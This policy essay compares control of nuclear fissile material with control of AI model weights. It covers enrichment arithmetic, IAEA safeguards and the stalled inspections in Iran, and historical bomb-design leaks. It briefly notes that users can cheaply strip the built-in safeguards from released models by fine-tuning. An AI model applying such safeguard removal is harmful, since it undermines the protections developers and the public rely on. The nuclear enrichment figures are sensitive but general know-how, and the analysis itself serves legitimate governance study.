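# Nuclear materials and AI model weights: controlling a dangerous technology with and without a material chokepoint

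## The argument and its premises

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states or to non-state groups. It works through treaties, export controls, intelligence and inspections. More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, nine states have the bomb and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case for the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning that they can serve peaceful or harmful ends.

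How far the lessons of nuclear control apply to AI models depends on a physical difference. A nuclear weapon contains a material that very few organisations can make, so a thief with a complete set of bomb drawings still has most of the work left to do. A trained AI model is a file, so stealing the file is enough to obtain the model.

### What a bomb needs and what a model needs

A state that wants a bomb needs nuclear material, design knowledge and skilled people. The material must be fissile, meaning it can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. In practice it is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the spent fuel. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers want. Enrichment raises that share to less than 5 per cent for ordinary power-reactor fuel and to about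 90 per cent for weapons. The designer must then bring enough material together, fast and precisely enough for the chain reaction to take hold, or the device will produce no nuclear yield.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study for the US Congress, called obtaining nuclear material the "greatest single obstacle" to building a bomb for most countries. It estimated that the cheapest open programme to make one bomb a year would cost about $200 million if there were no international controls, and that a larger clandestine programme could cost ten to fifty times as much. Much design information remains secret, but it is a lesser obstacle because a determined state can reconstruct it with time and money.

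Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list the ingredients of an AI model as data, algorithms and compute (computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips), along with the talent of the people who combine them. In training, thousands of chips process the data and adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights and a short program that applies them make up the working model. It can run without the training data, and the chips that trained it can be used for other work.

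Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computing power than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips.

### When an input is a chokepoint

The Office of Technology Assessment advised putting controls on the steps that newcomers find hard, because steps that use common equipment and know-how make poor targets. This advice applies well beyond weapons. The ideal target is a chokepoint, a scarce input that every route to a capability requires and that someone can watch or withhold.

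Sastry and colleagues give four tests for whether anyone can monitor or withhold an input: whether outsiders can detect it, whether its holder can keep others from using it, whether an inspector can count it, and whether only a few producers supply it. They score each ingredient of AI, and the trained model, on these tests.

| Test | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
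| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Countable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Fissile material does well on the same tests. Inspectors can weigh it, and few states can make it. It is also radioactive, so instruments at a border can detect it, whereas a chip gives off nothing, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Detection is still not certain. Western intelligence agencies did not discover one of Iraq's enrichment programmes until after the 1991 Gulf War.

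In the last column of the table, a trained model scores high on concentration because only a few organisations can produce one at the frontier. That score applies only before a leak. Afterwards, anyone with a copy could supply the model to others, so the small number of original producers no longer makes it easier to control.

An input can pass all four tests and still fail as a chokepoint if there is a way around it. Perfect control of uranium enrichment would not stop a state that used plutonium instead, so a non-proliferation regime has to cover both. Chips present the same problem in a worse form. Sastry and colleagues compare them to uranium, and nobody trains a frontier model without them, but a person who obtains finished weights does not need to train a model at all.

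### Goods that copying does not use up

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, classifies goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it, whether by law or by technical means such as encryption. A kilogram of plutonium is rival, but many people can use the same bomb design or computer file at once.

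Romer contrasted a design with the ability to add. A photocopier can reproduce a design for almost nothing, but teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, because the skill is tied to a human body. Model weights do not fit neatly into either category, because they hold something that works like a skill but can be copied like a design.

Quah (2003), in *Digital Goods and the New Economy*, showed that for anything that consists of a string of 0s and 1s, any copy is the good itself. Someone can gain it without the first owner losing it, and the owner may never find out. Nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that material is not going into weapons, rely heavily on the opposite property. States declare their inventories, so material removed without permission leaves a shortfall against the records, whereas copying a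 file leaves the original in place.

The two cases differ in how much of the total cost lies in the part that can be copied. They don't differ in ease of copying, since a bomb design copies as easily as any other file. Romer writes output as F(A, X), where A stands for the nonrival inputs and X for the rival ones. Doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output, F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), because a second factory can work from the same design as the first. Someone who steals A therefore avoids the cost of creating it but must still obtain X.

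For a bomb, A is the design, while X includes the fissile material, which is generally the most expensive and difficult part to obtain. For an AI model, A is the weights, which took training compute and researchers' labour to produce, and X is the chips and electricity for running the model. Stealing A therefore saves a bomb-maker a modest part of the total cost, but it saves someone who wants to use a model most of it, at least if a few copies are enough. Running thousands of copies at once would still require a large X.

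### The five premises

With these distinctions in hand, the argument goes as follows.

1. Nuclear secrets leaked.
2. The leaks did limited damage, because fissile material stayed hard to get.
3. Model weights carry the capability itself.
4. Weights copy at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies.
5. So secrecy about weights has no equally strong barrier behind it.

The central observation comes from Sastry and colleagues, who wrote in an appendix to their paper that there are "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation" to the release of model weights. They noted that knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to build one, so a bad actor who gains that knowledge does not seriously threaten the non-proliferation regime. Public weights, however, would let someone with moderate machine learning expertise use a model without the compute needed to train it. They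 concluded that AI developers need strong cybersecurity and that governments should adopt controls before capable weights become widely available.

"No obvious parallels" is arguably too strong. Stealing a finished weapon, or fissile material ready for use, is a fair parallel to stealing weights, since the thief skips the expensive step in both cases. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that buying either on the black market could be many times cheaper than producing it. But stealing a bomb gives the thief only one bomb and deprives the owner of it. A better claim would be that nothing in the nuclear record resembles the theft of a weapon that the thief can then copy at will.

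The first premise is the least likely to be false. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, and the premise would be false only if they and later leakers passed on nothing of value.

The second premise is a causal claim and is much more open to challenge. It would be false if something other than material had held proliferation back, such as practical skill that can't be learned from documents, or a lack of desire for the bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives the official estimates for one useful case. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran needed "probably less than one week" to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Estimates for the remaining steps were much longer, about a year according to a State Department official in 2022 and several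 months according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2023. US intelligence also assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran had almost overcome the material barrier but still had no bomb, partly because technical work remained and partly because its leaders had not ordered one. However, a year of weapon work looks like a smaller obstacle than enrichment, since Iran had been building enrichment plants since the early 2000s.

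Premise 3 fails if the thief cannot use the stolen weights. That could happen if running them usefully took more chips than the thief could get, or depended on software and staff that remained with the developer.

Few dispute premise 4's claim that copying is cheap, and recent work on models that developers release on purpose supports its claim about recall. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot take back such models after release, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, a short course of further training. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that removing them is easy and inexpensive. A stolen model cannot be recovered either, but it may not spread widely, because a government that steals a model has reasons to keep it to itself.

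The fifth line is a conclusion, and it follows from the other four only if we also assume that someone who holds the weights needs nothing else scarce to cause the harm they intend. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a situation in which this assumption would fail. It says that under most plausible international agreements restricting some kinds of AI research, anyone who wanted AI systems to do the forbidden work would need both capable weights and unmonitored chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses another possibility, a proposal for chips that execute instructions only when several parties have cryptographically signed them, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person's authorisation. Either arrangement would put a second barrier behind the secrecy of the weights. Both depend on chip controls that somebody would first have to build and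 enforce, and a misuse that needs only a few dozen chips might escape them anyway.

Model weights would be no safer if both nuclear premises were false. The premises matter because they undercut the inference that, since the world got by after secrecy failed for the bomb, it will get by again if secrecy fails for AI. If the world got by because bombs require fissile material, the nuclear precedent doesn't support that inference.

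The premises also do not settle what anyone should do. Klyman and Piliero accept that released models will spread and conclude that governments should concentrate on norms of behaviour, whereas Sastry and colleagues conclude that protection must be stronger and come earlier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect, but accepts that limits can reduce real risks when capabilities are extreme.

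### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses a thought experiment that helps show how much the material barrier matters. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have followed if Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

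Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but his colleagues would not stop publishing unless he explained the danger, and explaining it would spread the secret. A government might close the physics departments, but the excluded physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would guess it. Laboratory staff would let information slip, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. A state could instead try to control the materials, but none could confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many cities.

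The story is invented, so it is not evidence of how people would behave. It is useful because the motives and the way secrets leak are recognisable from real history. No rare material is required, so control depends entirely on secrecy. Bostrom also considers a milder case, "moderately easy nukes", in which five semi-skilled people work for a year to produce one small bomb. He thinks most cities might well survive that. Barriers therefore vary in strength, and even a modest one can matter a great deal.

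The most obvious difference between model weights and Szilard's secret is that a nuclear explosion in a city is always a catastrophe, whereas most uses of an AI model are harmless. None of the five premises concerns how much harm a leaked model could do. Bostrom regards it as an open question whether any technology will make the world vulnerable in his sense. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is drifting towards easy nukes, because he has seen no data series that shows such a trend. He also warns that extreme cases make a poor basis for policy. That is a good reason not to read the thought experiment as a forecast.

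A second difference is that glass and batteries are everywhere, while the chips that run a large model are less common, and someone might track them at sufficient scale.

But the most important difference for secrecy is that model weights are much harder to rediscover. In Bostrom's story, a clever student can work out the secret alone, so Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best. No one can work out a frontier model's weights by thinking. Without access to the original, the only way to get equivalent weights is to train a model, which takes a lot of compute. Keeping weights secret therefore offers protection that Szilard could not have achieved through secrecy, although Sastry and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to bring any given capability within reach of ever smaller developers.

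## Fissile material as a chokepoint

Every real nuclear weapon has needed uranium, and no state has found a way around this physical requirement. The "easy nukes" in Bostrom's thought experiment need only glass, metal and a battery.

### Why every route starts with uranium

When neutrons strike certain very heavy nuclei, the nuclei split and release energy and more neutrons. If each generation of neutrons splits more nuclei than the one before, the chain reaction grows by itself. Perhaps a dozen kinds of nucleus were known to split in 1946, but few could keep a chain reaction going. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a US government study of how to control atomic energy, concluded that uranium is the only natural substance that can do so. Within natural uranium, the rare isotope uranium-235 maintains the reaction.

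Thorium can also be used to make fissile material, but this normally still requires uranium. A reactor can turn thorium into uranium-233, which is fissile, but thorium cannot start a chain reaction, so the reactor first needs uranium or plutonium, which is itself made from uranium. A powerful particle accelerator could in principle supply the neutrons instead, but there is no sign that anyone has made a bomb's worth of material that way.

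The report judged that fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, would not be achieved on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb six years later. But a hydrogen bomb still needs fissile material, because it uses a fission explosion to start the fusion.

Two routes lead from uranium ore to a bomb. The first is enrichment. Uranium-235 and the much more common uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by their difference in mass, which is just over 1 per cent. Most modern plants turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges. One centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so operators link many together. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium.

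The other route is plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. It forms when uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so a chemical process can separate them, but spent fuel is so radioactive that operators must do this by remote control behind thick shielding. Some reactors run on natural uranium, so a state can take this route without enriching uranium.

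Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, and many countries have some. What is scarce is the ability to turn it into fissile material, which takes an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a separation plant. The first planners of nuclear control hoped to start controls earlier in the process, at the mine.

### The plan to own the material

In early 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee on controlling atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its board of consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's main scientific voice. Their report started from the fact that atomic energy came only from uranium, with thorium as a supplement, which put boundaries on the problem of control. If atomic energy might soon come from "clay or iron", the report said, protection against misuse would be "vastly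 more difficult".

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspection alone could not work. If states ran their own mines, reactors and separation plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to detect the misuse of plants that states were allowed to run. The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous activities. The Authority would control all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries, large reactors and separation plants. States and companies could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, using material leased from the Authority.

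Under this arrangement, any other uranium mine or separation plant would be illegal. The report stated that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", so an inspector would only have to find the mine or plant. The authors accepted that a state might hide one operation, but thought a whole secret programme, from mine to bomb, would be too large to conceal.

Two of the report's technical assumptions look weaker today. It assumed that rich uranium deposits occur only in special geological conditions, which would limit the area to survey, but prospectors later found usable uranium on every inhabited continent. It also relied on "denatured" material, which has been treated to make it unfit for bombs. Denaturing works for uranium, because only enrichment can reverse dilution with uranium-238, but it works much less well for plutonium, because even plutonium from ordinary power reactors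 can be used in a weapon.

But the plan failed for political reasons. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishment for violators that no state could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing bombs destroyed before any system of control began. Under the American plan, the United States would give up its weapons only in stages, as the controls took effect. Soviet leaders would have had to open their territory to foreign surveyors and abandon their programme while the United States still had the bomb. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

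Uranium was as indispensable as the report claimed, so the failure does not count against the idea of a chokepoint. A chokepoint provides a place to exert control, but states still have to agree on who should exert it, and those already working on a bomb have the most to lose by agreeing.

The eventual system was close to the one the report had warned against. The IAEA, founded in 1957, does not own the world's uranium or the plants that process it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets its members enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes if they accept inspection. An enrichment plant is therefore not in itself a violation, so inspectors have to establish what it is for and whether any material is missing.

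### How much of the work comes early

How worrying a peaceful enrichment plant is depends on how far its product is from weapons-grade uranium. As engineers measure enrichment, fuel at 5 per cent is much closer to 90 per cent than the percentages suggest, and uranium at 60 per cent is more than two-thirds of the way there.

They use a quantity called separative work. A plant takes in feed and splits it into a product, which is richer in uranium-235, and a leftover stream called tails, which is poorer. Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails, and f, p and t the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Nothing disappears, so

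F = P + T and F·f = P·p + T·t.

The separative work S is

S = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

The value function, V, measures how well sorted a mixture is. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure form. Separative work is the total value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in. It is measured in kilograms, and engineers call each kilogram a separative work unit, or SWU.

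Take 1 kg of product at 90 per cent, made from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, with tails at 0.3 per cent. The mass equations give

F = (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218 kg

and so about 217 kg of tails. The values are V(0.90) = 1.76, V(0.003) = 5.77 and V(0.00711) = 4.87. Multiplying each by its mass, before rounding, gives

S ≈ 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 ≈ 193 SWU.

If the operators pause at 60 per cent, they need about 1.5 kg of uranium at that level to finish with 1 kg at 90 per cent. Making that 1.5 kg takes 188 SWU by the same formula, so only about 4.5 SWU remain to reach 90 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other stopping points.

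| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at this level for 1 kg at 90 per cent | Work done so far | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 per cent (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 19 kg | 137 SWU | 71 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100 per cent |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because most of the unwanted material is removed early, as the second column shows. Getting from natural uranium to 5 per cent means removing about 199 kg, nearly all of it uranium-238, compared with half a kilogram to get from 60 to 90 per cent. A different choice of tails would change the totals, but most of the work would still come early.

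A country that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already lawfully done about 70 per cent of the work of enriching that uranium to weapons grade. This is the plainest form of the dual-use problem, and it is why limiting the enrichment level alone is not enough. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited both the enrichment level, to 3.67 per cent, and the stockpile, to 300 kg. Having most of the separation work already done also helps explain the American estimate that Iran was less than a week away from enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

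### How inspectors keep count

Safeguards begin with a declaration in which each NPT member without nuclear weapons tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and describes the design of its facilities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report to the agency's governing board, lists 22 facilities that Iran has declared, along with one other location.

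Under the original rule for declaring new nuclear plants, a state normally had to describe a plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The current rule requires the first information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the current rule in February 2021. According to the IAEA, every other state with significant nuclear activities and a comparable agreement applies it.

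Inspectors then check the declaration much as auditors check a shop's stock. For each area of a plant they take the opening inventory, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they measure:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory.

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is rarely exactly zero, because weighing and sampling have errors and some material sticks to pipes. These errors hardly matter at a small site, but at a large one they can hide a large amount of missing material. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kg.

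The IAEA judges whether a gap of that size is serious by comparing it with the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the uranium-235 it contains. The 80 kg in the example is therefore ten significant quantities. These figures include an allowance for waste during manufacture, and a skilled weapons programme might need less, so the significant quantity is better treated as an accounting convention than as a physical threshold.

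The agency also aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium (which it defines as uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more) within a month. For low-enriched uranium the goal is a year, since that material would need further enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb.

Inspectors cannot stand beside every container, so they use seals and cameras between visits. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and a camera records who came and went. If both are intact, inspectors can rely on their previous measurement. They call this continuity of knowledge, and when it is lost, they have to measure the material again.

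All of this concerns declared material. Iraq's secret enrichment programme showed that a state could pass inspections at its declared sites while enriching uranium elsewhere. The IAEA responded by adopting environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and laboratories check the cloths for microscopic particles. Enriched uranium has a different mix of isotopes from natural uranium, so even a few particles can show what went on in a building, sometimes years later.

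The agency also introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021 as well. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material unless the protocol is in force. The IAEA (2025) estimated that applying the protocol in Iran and monitoring the 2015 deal would cost €10.4 million a year, which is little compared with military spending.

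### Controls on what suppliers sell

Export controls supplement inspections of what a state already has by limiting what it can buy. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first common guidelines in 1978.

The guidelines include a trigger list, which covers nuclear material, reactors and equipment made specially for enrichment or for separating plutonium. Exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. In 1992, after inspectors learned how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its programme, the group added a second list of dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools and high-strength metals. The group's members also agreed to supply trigger-list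 items only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, though in 2008 they made an exception for India.

These rules control the machines that make fissile material rather than the material itself. This control is weaker, because machine tools have many legitimate buyers and nobody tracks the world's supply of them. The group is not a treaty organisation. Each government applies the guidelines through its own laws, and a supplier outside the group, such as the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, can ignore them. Export controls can still make a programme slower and more expensive, and a suspicious order sometimes gives intelligence agencies their first sign that a programme exists.

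### What the count in Iran made possible

Iran has tested this system more severely than any other country in recent years. It is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA knew this because Iran had declared the material and inspectors had measured it, but the inspectors had no power to stop Iran from producing it. The IAEA can report what a state accumulates, and other states must decide how to respond.

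On June 12, 2025, the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Inspectors had found traces of uranium there. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), Western officials suspect that the traces are evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003. Iran maintains that its nuclear programme is entirely peaceful. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the finding, and the United States joined in on June 22.

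The agency could say what Iran had on the day the bombing began. The IAEA put the total at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, of which 9,040.5 kg was in the form of uranium hexafluoride:

| Enrichment | Amount as of June 13, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20 per cent | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the last item. The agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's declarations and the plants' past output.

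The last row is less than 5 per cent of the hexafluoride by weight, but it matters most. At 60 per cent enrichment, about 41.7 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity, so the 440.9 kg in the stock amounts to 10.6 significant quantities. This fits the warning by Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, that the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs. Grossi added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

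The bombing damaged Iran's enrichment plants far more than its stock of enriched uranium. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the plants, not counting one that inspectors had never seen. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged it likely that the uranium enriched to 60 per cent had survived.

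Even so, governments knew from the earlier count how much material to look for and where it had last been. In an interview for Sputnik's *IAEA believes enriched uranium stocks are still inside Iran's nuclear facilities* (2026), Grossi said the agency had known the exact place and amount before the war and had since watched the sites by satellite. It had seen no major movement, so Grossi thought it reasonable to believe the material was still there, though only inspectors on the ground could confirm this. Much of the most highly enriched uranium was probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, in central Iran.

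The count also sets an upper limit of 440.9 kg on Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, unless Iran had undeclared stocks or has enriched more since. Moving that uranium to a new hiding place does not create more, whereas a stolen model file can be copied any number of times.

A physical stock can also be part of a bargain. Iran could dilute its stock or send it abroad under seal, and inspectors could check that it had gone. Under the 2015 deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. Iran no longer had that uranium, whereas a state that handed back a stolen model could keep a copy.

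### What the world lost when the counting stopped

In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law. Inspectors later returned to the sites that the bombing had spared, and by late February 2026 they had visited all of them except an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material. Iran did not let them into the bombed sites. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency halted its inspections.

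The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated June 4, states that the agency could no longer provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The report still gives the 440.9 kg figure, but as an estimate for a date almost a year earlier. The only plant inspectors had been able to visit since the new attacks was the Bushehr nuclear power station.

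Inspecting Bushehr is a poor substitute for inspecting Iran's other nuclear sites. Its reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, as the Associated Press noted in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026, the IAEA had gone 17 months without checking the uranium it should check every month.

Satellite images give the IAEA only part of the information it needs. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. It had also seen activity at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm its purpose. Inspectors cannot weigh or sample a lorry's cargo from a satellite image, and a few hundred kilograms of uranium is not a large load.

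The most worrying gap is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it to the IAEA on June 12, 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it on June 13, but the bombing began that morning. In a confidential report of November 13, 2026, which Reuters saw, the IAEA said that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, and that it was "increasingly concerned" about Iran's refusal to let it in. Iran told the agency in February that the plant had also been attacked, but inspectors have not been able to confirm this.

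A secret plant starting from natural uranium would have to do all the separative work itself. One starting from uranium at 60 per cent would have only about 2 per cent of that work left to do, so it could be far smaller and easier to hide. No one outside Iran knows how many centrifuges the country has, because in February 2021 inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts. Iranian officials have said that the country is no longer enriching uranium. That may well be true, given the damage to its known plants, but the agency cannot check it.

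The Acheson-Lilienthal report would have treated a refusal of inspections as a danger signal. The bombing makes Iran's refusal harder to interpret. A state hiding material would refuse inspections, but so might a state that feared another attack. According to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran argues that there is no solid guarantee that information from inspections would not guide further strikes, and it points to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman ruled out better cooperation while the situation lasts, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

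This argument has some merit, whatever Iran's motives, because an accurate declaration of where the uranium is would also be a list of targets. But the legal position is against Iran. Grossi replied in February that a state cannot make safeguards conditional on the removal of threats. In September the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, added that there was no technical or nuclear safety reason for keeping inspectors out. The United States had itself bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which may help explain why the four governments' argument has not persuaded Iran.

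Enforcement has stalled too. On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The last such report, in 2006, led to a series of UN sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) points out that the Council is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China voted against the board's resolution and can veto any measure. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Talks were deadlocked by November 19, when the four Western governments again pressed Iran at a board meeting.

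If inspectors do return, they will be able to weigh and sample whatever they find and compare it with the 440.9 kg. But the amounts may not match, because some of the uranium may be under rubble and the strikes may have ruptured containers and scattered their contents. The accounting equation includes losses, but nobody measured these losses when they happened. If 42 kg were missing, the inspectors might be unable to tell whether the bombing had dispersed it or Iran had hidden enough for a bomb.

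## Nuclear secrecy and what its leaks were worth

Nobody can count the copies of a bomb design the way inspectors can weigh uranium. The United States tried to keep designs secret, but much of the information got out through official publication, espionage and independent rediscovery. The argument's first premise, that nuclear secrets leaked, is easy to confirm, but it is harder to establish how much the leaks helped those who received them and whether a shortage of nuclear material was what limited their usefulness.

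### What the United States published

The most valuable information was that a bomb could work at all, and the United States revealed this by bombing Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had run only a modest research effort during the war, but within weeks of the bombing Stalin made the bomb a top priority. Later tests had a similar effect elsewhere. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), Britain's first test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb. China's test in 1964 showed developing countries that they might be able to build one too.

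Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report disclosed that the project had made two fissile materials, uranium-235 and plutonium, and described in general terms how they were made. It also gave the principle of the gun design, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium into another. It left out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. It said little about the chemistry and machining of plutonium, which Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* counts among the project's real secrets. American officials published the report because they wanted an informed public debate and hoped to prevent wild speculation. The decision alarmed British officials, who were more cautious.

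The Smyth report helped foreign governments mainly by narrowing their search. The Manhattan Project had pursued several methods at once because nobody knew which would succeed. Readers of the report knew that both enriched uranium and plutonium had worked, so they could start with one without much risk of choosing a material that wouldn't. MacKenzie and Spinardi think this helped the Soviet Union considerably. It concentrated on plutonium first, though it still had to build a reactor to produce it.

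### What the spies delivered

Soviet intelligence knew about Western bomb research by September 1941, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their study. The Soviets' best-known source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945, a month before the first test, Fuchs gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and a sketch with measurements. Other sources supplied much more. *Notes on Dark Sun*, which draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of reports, most of them American, in the intelligence service's safes after the war.

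It is hard to imagine a better leak than Fuchs's papers, which reached Yuli Khariton, the leader of the Soviet design work, in the second half of 1945. Khariton's team was already working on its own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Khariton later wrote that the information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", because Soviet scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He first asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why the design team needed so many, but it eventually needed many times that number. Engineering caused the most trouble, especially casting large, uniform pieces of explosive and setting them all off at the same moment.

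Khariton had a reason to play down the spies' contribution, since crediting them would have diminished his team's achievement. But the historian David Holloway also put their contribution fairly low, estimating that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Khariton's team tested a bomb of its own design in 1951, which is consistent with this estimate.

The saving was not larger partly because the Soviet Union had no plutonium. Its first production reactor did not start until June 1948, so even perfect drawings could not have produced a bomb in 1946. This is good evidence for the second premise, that leaks did limited damage because material stayed hard to get. But even limited damage may matter. The Soviet test came ten months before the Korean War began, and historians disagree about whether the test made Stalin bolder.

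Britain is a useful comparison because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended American cooperation, and the written records stayed in the United States. The British team compiled a manual from memory, with particular help from Fuchs, who remembered the work unusually well because he had passed so much of it to the Soviet Union. Even so, the British took five years to copy the bomb. In 1944 planners had expected a post-war atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The team had to repeat experiments whose results it had left in New Mexico, and found that its explosive castings shrank unevenly as they set.

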